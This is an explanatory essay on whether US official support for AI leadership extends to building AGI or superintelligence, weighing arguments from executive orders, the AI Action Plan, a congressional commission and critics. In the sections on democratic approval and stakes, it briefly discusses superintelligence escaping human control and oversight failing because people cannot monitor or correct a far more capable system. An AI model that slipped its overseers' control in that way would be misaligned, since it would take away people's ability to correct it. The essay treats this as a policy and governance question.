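# Whether official backing for AI leadership covers building AGI or superintelligence

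## The question and the terms it turns on

Many governments have made leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) a national aim. Leadership here means being ahead of other countries in developing and using the technology, and governments usually want it for economic and security reasons. The companies that build the most advanced systems have the further aim of building AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and then AI that surpasses them. People disagree about whether a government that endorses AI leadership thereby endorses the companies' further aim.

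The United States is the main case. In January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its stated purposes were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, according to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile. "Dominance" is his administration's stronger word for leadership. He used both words that December in a second order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that US leadership in AI would promote the country's security and its "dominance across many domains". A third order, of June 2026, repeats "global AI dominance" and adds a policy of cultivating the country's "advanced AI-enabled capabilities", according to the Federal Register (2026). The president does not mention a machine that equals or outdoes human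 beings in any of these passages.

*Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a September 2026 paper from ChatGPT developer OpenAI, states the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It lists an automated AI researcher among the things OpenAI is building on the way. Two months later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They looked ahead to superintelligence, though they wanted limits on how far it should exceed people. They also wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which ties the company's aim to the government's.

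A country leads in AI when it is ahead of other countries, whatever level the technology has reached, while artificial general intelligence is defined by comparison with human ability. A country could therefore lead for decades with systems far less capable than people, or build a system that equals people and still come second. The two aims coincide only if countries keep competing until AI reaches the human level and beyond, and much of the disagreement is about whether a government that enters the competition has committed to going that far.

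### AGI, superintelligence and frontier AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Definitions differ mainly over which humans the machine has to match and on how many tasks. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal define AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive function that humans now perform, at the level of the median human or better. They also quote OpenAI's definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which tasks or which humans.

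The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts about the future of AI, uses a much stricter definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), reports that the institute asked its panel to imagine a system that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. In a survey of April and May 2026, the panel's median date for such a system was 2050. Lee compares this with the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose last forecast for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Benaich gives no definition, and Lee complains that nobody will be able to tell whether he was right.

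The choice between these definitions can change what a government has endorsed. Suppose an official announces in late 2026 that the country must keep its lead in AI. Under the median-human definition, AGI is not far from the systems the official already has in mind. Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi on 2 November that AI is now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). He has a commercial interest in that judgement, and a system can outdo scientists at much of their work and still fail the "any cognitive function" part of Lazar and Pascal's definition. But someone using their definition can fairly argue that a government that wants better versions of today's systems wants AGI, whatever word it uses. That argument is much weaker under the institute's definition, because an official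 could back many years of steady improvement without contemplating a machine that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all their desk work.

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. To explain how it goes beyond AGI, Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes the definition given by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". The size of the gap depends on how AGI is defined. A machine at the level of the median human would be far from superintelligence, while one that met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard would be much closer. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has also used "Super Intelligence", with capitals, as its name for AI in general. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new name means the same as the old one for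 now. From here on, "superintelligence" without capitals has the meaning that researchers and developers give it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026. Governments use the term readily. The June 2026 order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". Support for frontier AI is support for whatever the best models turn out to be, with no target or limit set for their ability.

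The same is true of the legal definition of AI on which Executive Order 14179 relies. CounselStack's copy of the statute, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". A spam filter fits that description and, on a plain reading, so would an AGI working on tasks that people had set for it. But a policy of leading in AI need not include building every kind of AI that the definition covers.

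In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores for the models of Anthropic, another leading developer, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that several forecasters brought forward their predicted dates for advanced AI after the estimate, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The same survey of reactions has a section on the many sceptics. Superintelligence remains hypothetical, with no agreed technical threshold for its arrival, as Outlook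 India noted later in November.

### Goal, permission and mandate

A client tells a builder to make her the best house in the street and returns a year later to find a tower. The builder points out that she set no limit on height and that no other building in the street compares with it. She answers that she asked for a house. Neither reading is absurd, and her instruction alone doesn't settle which is right. It would help to know whether she had seen the plans, what she wanted the house for, and whether the builder was already famous for towers. The scope of an instruction or endorsement is what it covers and what it leaves out. A later section sets out five tests for judging scope.

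The example also shows that "backing" can mean more than one thing. If the client had asked for a tower, she would have adopted the builder's goal as her own. A government does this when it declares that it wants something to exist, or directs money and staff towards it. Executive Order 14179 adopts AI dominance as a goal. Showing that a government has adopted AGI or superintelligence as a goal would require a comparable commitment to systems at that level, or a convincing argument that the commitment to dominance includes one.

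Permission is weaker than backing. A government permits the building of superintelligence as long as it does not prohibit it, whether because it approves, doubts that superintelligence is possible, dislikes regulation in general, or has not considered the matter. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That leaves the companies a great deal of freedom, but it is poor evidence that the administration shares every aim they pursue, since a government can be just as hands-off about a product in which it has no interest.

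To claim a mandate is to claim that voters authorised a particular policy by their vote. People readily make such claims on thin evidence. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". They cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That poll result shows how much the subject mattered to voters, but not which policy they wanted. Even if the mandate to "address" AI is real, a legislator could carry it out by speeding up development or by banning part of it.

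The three kinds of backing do not always occur together. A president can adopt a goal that no voter heard about during the campaign, and a legislature can permit for years something that most of its members would vote against if a bill came to the floor. Anyone who argues that developers have official backing therefore has to specify which kind they mean, because evidence of one kind does not establish another. In particular, the fact that a government has not prohibited something does not show that it has adopted it as a goal.

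### Voters, legislators and the executive

Who gives the backing matters as much as what kind it is. In the United States, it has come most often from the executive, through presidential orders that direct federal agencies. A president can issue or revoke these orders quickly. In his December 2025 order, Trump recalled that he had revoked his predecessor's approach to AI, and a later president could do the same to his orders. Backing from Congress in a statute is harder to obtain but lasts longer, because undoing it takes another statute.

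Individual legislators can take the opposite position from the president. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A proposal by two members is not a position of Congress, but it shows why one needs to check which part of the government holds a view of superintelligence before calling it "the government's" view.

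Voters are the hardest of the three to read because they choose between candidates who each stand for a bundle of policies, and hardly any ballot asks about AI separately. Yet a claim of democratic authority has to trace back to voters, either directly through an election or indirectly through the officials they elected and the laws those officials passed.

### Three answers, and why the question matters

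One answer is that the country with the most capable AI leads, so a government that backs leadership also backs AGI and superintelligence. A second is that the endorsement does not extend to AGI or superintelligence, because wanting to be competitive and secure is different from wanting machines that surpass people. A third is that no official backing is needed, since private companies may pursue any lawful aim with their own money. This third view is compatible with either of the others, because it concerns whether the scope of the endorsement matters, not what that scope is. The comparison with a builder's client fits the third view badly, because the client hired the builder, whereas the AI companies set their own aims and would have had them without any government strategy.

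The answer matters because such systems could affect people who have only heard the question framed as one of national competitiveness. Lazar and Pascal give an example that does not depend on AI rebelling. If AGI is better than most humans at all cognitive tasks, it is probably also better at governing, including designing and implementing rules. Clubs, workplaces and public agencies would then have a strong incentive to give it those jobs, and eventually to let it set their priorities too. A voter who agrees that the country should stay ahead of its rivals has not expressed an opinion about giving AI this role. Lazar and Pascal therefore call for "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails", meaning a public decision on whether to build AGI at all before rules on how to build it safely.

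OpenAI has accepted part of the point. Its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world "should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", and admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Bounds and defaults concern how the systems behave once they exist. Lazar and Pascal would add that the public should also decide whether the systems are built at all. A government could supply that decision only if its backing covered the goal of building AGI or superintelligence.

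## The case that backing AI leadership includes building AGI and superintelligence

Most people who make this case work close to government but do not run it. They include Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group that advises on technological competition; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and members of a commission that advises Congress on China. Four arguments support their view, and someone can accept one while rejecting the rest.

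### Leading at a moving frontier

The White House published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. In his newsletter piece *Winning the AI Race*, Bajraktari repeated his organisation's advice that the plan's ultimate purpose should be American leadership "culminating in the achievement of prosperous and secure artificial general intelligence", and added that this objective was necessary. He treats AGI as the end point of leadership, so in his view it needs no separate endorsement.

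The argument for inclusion starts from the premise that leading in a technology means having its most advanced form. If developers succeed in their efforts to keep advancing AI, its most advanced form will one day be AGI and later superintelligence. A government that wants to lead and has set no stopping point therefore wants AGI and superintelligence too. Similarly, a government that resolved in 1935 to lead the world in aviation would not have needed a new resolution when jets replaced propellers.

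But the argument depends on a continuous frontier, meaning a single scale of ability on which AGI and superintelligence are simply further along. Aviation is a counterexample, because speed was one of several frontiers and the United States could give it up and still lead. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and American firms went on leading the world market in airliners for decades.

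Much recent writing on AI leadership also describes several frontiers. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the China commission, Luong (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of winning "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". She cites a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that in January 2026 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a composite of benchmarks but cost $1.20 per million tokens (the units of text by which companies charge), against $4.81 for GPT-5.2. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) fears that cheap and adequate Chinese models will spread through American firms as Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment once did. A country could lose this way even if it had the most capable model in the world. In June 2026 a commission with members from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic took a similar view in the Atlantic Council's *US leadership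 in the age of AI* (2026), calling a strategy that focuses solely on frontier models "insufficient" and giving adoption equal priority.

But "insufficient" does not mean unnecessary, and the same commission stressed that keeping the lead in capability is urgent. Customers adopt a cheap model only if it is good enough, and that standard rises as frontier models improve. Better reasoning also improves almost everything people do with AI, whereas airlines could do without supersonic flight. A government that wants to lead in AI therefore wants better frontier models. Because these models improve in small steps, it is hard to say at which step the government's endorsement ends.

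This reply works well for AGI if AGI is defined modestly, for example as a machine at the level of the median human, but less well for superintelligence. Benchmark scores can improve steadily while something that matters to the people who gave the endorsement changes abruptly, such as whether they can still supervise the system.

The argument has another gap, because a country can lead without AGI as long as its rivals don't have it either.

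### If a rival gets there first

Aschenbrenner's argument would close that gap. He makes the case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He concedes that leadership in most military technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, is desirable but "not strictly necessary", because a country can make up for falling behind in one by being strong in others. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

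Aschenbrenner compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 deaths, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even let whoever held it destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He also expects China to compete, by building power plants faster than the United States and by stealing the American companies' methods.

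The necessity argument holds that the US policy of AI dominance includes building superintelligence. The government wants a position that no rival can overturn. A rival that had superintelligence first could overturn it, and China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, so the United States can secure its dominance only by building it first. The aim of dominance comes from Trump's orders, and the forecasts come from Aschenbrenner, who wrote before the orders were issued.

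Michael Kuiken, a member of the China commission, gave a shorter version of the argument in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", so it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Asked about humans losing control, he said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government, and that the United States would have to confront the risks along the way. This is a reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but it does little to show that a race is unavoidable or that an American AGI would stay under American control.

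The whole necessity argument depends on the race ending decisively. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, observes that Aschenbrenner's forecasts converge on a single decisive event. Without such an event, a country that came second would lose some advantage for some time, as it does with stealth aircraft, and superintelligence would be another technology in which Aschenbrenner says leadership is not strictly necessary.

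Finishing first might not be decisive. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes Aschenbrenner's comparison to the atomic bomb, because a country can keep most military technologies to itself only by controlling a whole industrial base. It asks which hard step in building AGI the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software that developers build around a model is a poor candidate, since a few engineers at one start-up made an effective version in a few months. A rival might also try to stop the leader from finishing. Aschenbrenner admits in a note that each side would have a big incentive to disable the other's superintelligence data centres before falling irreversibly behind. Even some people who take superintelligence very seriously reject the crash programme that his argument suggests. Nusca (2025), in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*,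 reports that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised the United States against a government-backed push of that kind.

Aschenbrenner can answer that the advantage need not be permanent. He argues that a lead of only months might be enough if AI systems take over AI research and go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic is at least consistent with this, although a rival's systems could speed up its research too. Aschenbrenner can also say that even a modest chance of permanent subordination to China would justify a great effort to avoid it.

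That answer may be good advice to a government, but it does not show what a government has already endorsed. Even if Aschenbrenner is right about what dominance requires, officials can sincerely want dominance without having accepted his means of achieving it, because they may doubt that superintelligence is coming or that it would be decisive.

A company that uses Aschenbrenner's argument to claim official backing for superintelligence also weakens its claim to build superintelligence on its own terms. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter, he calls it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading developers merging more or less voluntarily and Congress appropriating trillions. He says he is mainly describing what will happen, whether or not people like it.

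The deadline in Aschenbrenner's forecast has not passed, but by October 2026 the US government had taken only some of the steps he predicted. Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which Eastern Eye describes as a body to coordinate the government's response and report within 120 days. It also reports that the AI companies had agreed to a voluntary framework, which Trump called "tremendous self-regulation". Neither is a government project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake in the forecast. A 2024 review on the legal-affairs site Lawfare pointed out that he was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis.

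### Backing an industry whose aims were public

The developers' aims were public when Trump signed Executive Order 14179 in January 2025. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had written publicly about how to govern superintelligence. Aschenbrenner recalled that AGI went that year from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders. Two months before the order, the China commission sent the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate a report whose first recommendation concerned AGI.

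The argument from knowledge relies on these dates. Officials backed the industry after its leaders had announced that they were building AGI and superintelligence. The officials knew of this aim and did not exclude it from their support. If someone who knowingly backs an enterprise, with no reservation about its purpose, also backs that purpose, then the officials endorsed building AGI and superintelligence as well as the companies.

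Knowingly supporting an organization does not always mean endorsing its goals. A city may pay a church to run a soup kitchen because it wants people to be fed, even though it knows the church hopes to win converts. Officials can likewise want jobs, tax revenue and better military software from AI companies without caring about the companies' larger ambitions. Some may have taken the talk of superintelligence for salesmanship, and it would be strange to say that they endorsed a goal they did not take seriously.

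A defender of the argument would point out that the city can tell the church not to preach at the people it feeds. Officials could have attached a similar condition to their support for AI, or simply stated a reservation, but the orders of 2025 contain neither. Their silence is also stronger evidence of support when the goal is a company's declared mission and achieving it would affect everyone. Disbelief in AGI was a better excuse for that silence in 2023 than it is in late 2026, when the president has appointed his intelligence chief to deal with the technology.

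Officials therefore cannot fairly claim surprise if the companies succeed. They have accepted a risk, which may make them partly responsible for the outcome. But accepting a risk is closer to permitting an outcome than to wanting it. We also can't infer much about the voters who elected them from what officials knew, because most voters had no reason to read a developer's essays on superintelligence.

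### Official bodies that have named the goal

The adoption argument is that a goal has official backing if an official body names it as a national goal, so the argument doesn't require interpreting silence. At least one such body has named AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), the China commission mentioned above, is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

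The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, at a scale that fitted "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". They also wanted the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a rating that would secure national priority for the project. They defined AGI as systems that at least equal human abilities in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes what most researchers would call superintelligence. An official document therefore links "leadership" to the developers' goal, in a very ambitious form.

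However, the USCC can only advise. Congress asked it to monitor and investigate the economic relationship with China and report its findings. Commissioner Leland Miller said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the commissioners try to look further ahead and recommend ideas that Congress "should be considering". The proposal also gave no specific investment strategy, according to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

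The recommendation's wording is a further difficulty for this case. The commissioners asked Congress to *establish* an AGI programme, which they would not have needed to do if the country already had one. Bajraktari, too, wrote of what the plan's purpose *should be*. Such advocacy is some evidence that the government had not yet adopted the goal.

Advisory bodies sometimes start policies that governments later adopt, but the commission's idea of an AGI project does not seem to have been gaining ground. In early 2025, according to Axios, the commissioners were circulating their report among lawmakers and administration officials. Later that year, Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with the commission's request on quantum technology, and the AI proposals it describes concern export controls on chips. By the time of USCC's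 *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the two members who had discussed the AGI project with Axios, Randall Schriver and Kuiken, were the commission's chair and vice chair. That report has 30 recommendations. The summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) (roughly, "Congress's annual China report is out") covers Chinese open-weight models, chip exports and data security, and does not mention an AGI programme. An amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) does mention AGI, but it would have a Pentagon unit monitor AGI development by China and other adversaries.

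A statement by the president would carry more weight than a commission's report, and Trump has come close to making one. In October 2026 he wrote that his new force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye. But he was using "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI, so the sentence is another endorsement of AI leadership. It covers building superintelligence only if one accepts the inclusion argument.

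The inclusion argument is the strongest of the four. It starts from something governments have undoubtedly endorsed, and the objection to it only narrows its conclusion. Backing for AI leadership plausibly covers each improvement on today's best models, and therefore AGI on a modest definition, but the case weakens as systems get closer to being impossible for people to supervise. If the necessity argument worked, it would show that the backing extends to superintelligence, but only for officials who share Aschenbrenner's forecast of how the race ends.

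## The case that backing AI leadership stops short of AGI and superintelligence

On the narrow reading, a government that backs AI leadership has endorsed only being ahead of other countries. Building AGI or superintelligence would need a separate decision. The best arguments for this reading come from writers who mostly had other aims. Some wanted the public to decide whether anyone should build AGI, some were criticising a gap in the US government's AI strategy, and some wanted to stop superintelligence altogether.

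### A green light before guardrails

Lazar and Pascal published their argument in February 2024, and Harvard's Ash Center reissued it a month later as *AGI and Democracy*, with a misprinted cover date of 2023. They argue that AGI is not inevitable, because people choose to build it, and that a few people at a few companies are currently making that choice. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. AGI could reshape the economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, so Lazar and Pascal consider it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue it on their own authority.

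Guardrails don't solve this problem, because anyone who writes a rule on how to build AGI safely has already assumed that a company may build it. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology when they choose to. Cloning is an easier case than AI, though, because many officials fear that a rival country will overtake theirs with AI, and no government had that fear about cloning.

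Lazar and Pascal welcome "democratic inputs", in which a developer consults the public, but distinguish them from democratic control because the company still sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome. They expect that once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, financial interests will determine the agenda whatever the company's legal structure. In 2016, for example, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. According to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, this never happened. Even if the public approved of AGI, Lazar and Pascal think the only reliably democratic way to build it would include a strong public developer alongside the private ones.

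Lazar and Pascal regard AGI as different in kind because institutions would have reason to let it govern. Earlier technologies changed what people had to decide about, but people might let AGI make the decisions. They might even give it blanket authority if problems arose faster than humans could process them. Lazar and Pascal argue that human supervisors would not prevent this, because decades of experience with automation, from factories to algorithmic trading, show that people who are meant to step in at critical moments fail to do so.

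This argument is much more persuasive for systems far above the median human than for AGI as Lazar and Pascal define it, since a machine at the median already meets their definition. Institutions would be tempted to let a machine govern mainly if it were better than most humans. A hospital would gain little from a machine that administered it only as well as the median person would, although such a machine might be cheap and tireless, which would tempt some institutions.

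Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, makes a similar argument about superintelligence. He says theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. A legislature can safely give power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If an agent given power understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood the agent, monitoring would break down. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligence with limited governing powers against six conditions, including accountability and people's ability to correct it, and concludes that it fails four. He thinks better institutional design can't fix two of those failures: citizens could not follow the reasons for decisions that bind them, and they could not effectively contest those decisions.

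Rost, like Lazar and Pascal, discusses what would be legitimate, not what any government has endorsed. Their work supports the narrow reading only if officials who back a policy expect to be able to change it. Any later president can revoke an executive order, so it would be odd to read one as approval of something that could end the government's power to reverse course.

Whether AGI differs in kind from current AI is disputed, and supporters of the view that it does concede some points against it. Lazar and Pascal say people already defer too easily to today's flawed systems and that AGI would make this worse, which is a difference of degree. Rost expects the problems he describes to become pressing well before superintelligence, as AI takes on more advisory work. He does not claim that the challenge is unprecedented in kind, because people have always delegated to agents who knew more than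 they did.

But the narrow reading does not need a sharp break. An invitation to stay for a few days does not cover two years, even though no exact day marks where it ends. Similarly, an endorsement of AI leadership could exclude superintelligence even if nobody can say exactly where the endorsement stops.

### What the AI Action Plan leaves out

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is a roadmap for winning "global dominance" in AI. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, immediately noted that it was "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, Pethokoukis (2025) saw the plan as an attempt at competitiveness policy, not a blueprint for a world of superintelligence. A week later, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) similarly complained that the plan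 did not consider how AGI and superintelligence would worsen the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing why an AI system does what it does.

These observations support an argument from silence for the narrow reading. The people who wrote the plan knew about AGI, and if the government had wanted to build it, its main AI strategy would have been the obvious place to say so. The plan does not mention AGI, so on this reading the government's commitment to dominance does not include it.

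The plan's omission of AGI is stronger evidence that official backing stops short of it because the drafters had certainly heard the suggestion to include it. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-innovation think tank, lists "the sui generis nature of AGI" (that AGI is in a class of its own) as one of three considerations behind its recommendations. Bajraktari's group wanted AGI to be the plan's ultimate purpose.

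An omission is still weak evidence, because drafters leave things out for many reasons. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, discussed his reasons in a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said he wrote for the officials of 2025 and also for the same officials in the near future, when they would be more "AGI pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming. He hoped they would then reread the plan and understand it differently. He wished it had said more explicitly that it was about "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff". He had kept mostly quiet about AI governance because few people in the administration were open to the subject and because he thought it was mainly a job for Congress, while the plan covered only what the executive could do alone.

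So the silence does not show that the plan's main drafter had only modest systems in mind, but that doesn't mean the government adopted AGI as a goal. Ball described the plan's outlook as "this is happening, and the government's not leading it", so the government had to work out how to use the change to increase American power. Preparing for a technology that others are developing is different from asking them to build it. Ball's hopes for future readers also can't be attributed to the president who issued the plan, since by his own account the most senior officials don't necessarily read every strategy document. He gave this account as he was about to join OpenAI, which has an interest in a generous reading.

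Strategies also omit many subjects that they plainly affect. The plan does not mention copyright, which a second AEI commentary calls "an odd omission" given the lawsuits over the material that companies use to train their models. Yet nobody concludes from this that American dominance in AI excludes models trained on copyrighted text. The plan's time horizon may explain many of its omissions. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes it as a set of near-term goals that the government could conceivably carry out, rather than "vague future modelling". Such a plan would leave out AGI whether its drafters wanted it or feared it.

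Some supporters of the plan welcomed the omission. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, calls AGI an arbitrary term that lacks a clear definition and is irrelevant to national policy. On that view, AGI was neither the government's goal nor a limit on its efforts, and a government that steadily pursued better AI could pass any given definition of AGI without noticing.

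Other readers thought the plan addressed AGI, though it does not use the term. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed what they called promising proposals for addressing critical AGI risks. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that the plan calls for investment in research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. But a government can fund such research because it expects others to build the technology, so the proposed investment is not evidence that the government wants to build AGI.

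The government plan's silence on AGI counts for more if whoever claims the government's support has to prove it. A developer that says Washington backs its AGI project will find no statement of that support in the plan. It would have to rely on the inclusion argument, that leading in a field that keeps advancing means building whatever comes next, and the plan's silence does not refute that argument.

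Law professors Craig Martin of Washburn University and Michael J. Kelly of Creighton University argue in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan makes AGI more dangerous by starting an arms race and weakening regulation, so that some company or state may reach AGI "inadvertently" and without adequate containment. This criticism is easy to confuse with the argument from silence. If they are right, the policy could lead to AGI even though nobody made that its aim. That is compatible with the narrow reading, but officials are still answerable for risks that their policy increases.

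### A step too large to approve by implication

A patient who tells a surgeon to do whatever it takes to stop the pain in her leg has not agreed to an amputation. Amputation might stop the pain, but it is so drastic and permanent that the surgeon has to ask first. When Trump launched the Action Plan, he said that the United States would do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI. According to the argument from stakes, this does not approve building superintelligence, which could permanently take away people's control of their future, or kill them. Approval would need clearer language than a general commitment to leadership. American courts sometimes require similarly clear language from Congress, as a later section explains.

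The best-known demand for explicit approval is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). By the following spring, the statement had more than 133,000 signatures, according to Rost. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is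 OK".

People at OpenAI may not have thought they had the public's approval either. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, recalled hearing that the company needed to sell the public on AGI or people would be angry and not let it be built. This is one critic's memory of office conversation, but people who believed the public had already approved would have had little reason to say it.

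### Debate, treaty, delay or ban

The people who make these arguments want very different things, and not all of their positions depend on the narrow reading. Pethokoukis supports the Action Plan and wants the government to keep pushing the technological frontier and deal with harms as they appear. He also asks for a discussion of machines that might outthink their makers ("We should talk about it!"). Lazar and Pascal ask for a debate too, but they want it to end in a public decision that could go against AGI.

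Martin and Kelly want a binding treaty, separate from other AI rules, that would govern the conditions for developing AGI and require reporting and verification. They rely on the precautionary principle, a rule of environmental law that uncertainty about a grave danger does not excuse inaction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for the scenario "AI 2027", wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, having concluded that people can slow it but not prevent it. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition that could one day be lifted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed its statement, described the proposal as simply a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Truthdig's writer goes furthest, calling it tyranny to build superintelligence without asking people, and wants AI companies to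 stop all research that makes AI more capable.

Agreement among these critics is thus weaker support for the narrow reading than it seems. A treaty on how to develop AGI would be useful even if the government had fully endorsed AGI, and perhaps more so. Truthdig's complaint is mostly about the companies and would apply whatever the White House had written. The critics also disagree about who would have to give approval. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* sees a compelling need for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity, while the McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* recommends "ordinary democracy", such as a public hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm. Such hearings would give a government little evidence of whether its citizens want superintelligence.

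### Would the same demand have blocked the printing press?

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology in history had met the statement's two conditions, and listed fire, the printing press, cars and mobile phones. Nobody voted on whether to build the internet, and many inventions that people now value alarmed the public at first. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, adds that majority control over what people may build can oppress minorities. He imagines an 80% Catholic town voting on whether its Muslim residents may build a mosque.

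Defenders of prior approval can answer that the examples differ in who bears the risk. A mosque burdens its neighbours very little, while a superintelligence that escaped control could harm people who had never heard of its maker. Governments also already require approval before a company sells a new drug or runs a nuclear reactor, and those industries survive. But a drug regulator approves a particular product on the basis of trials, without asking the public whether it wants better medicine, and nobody yet knows what the equivalent of a trial would be for superintelligence.

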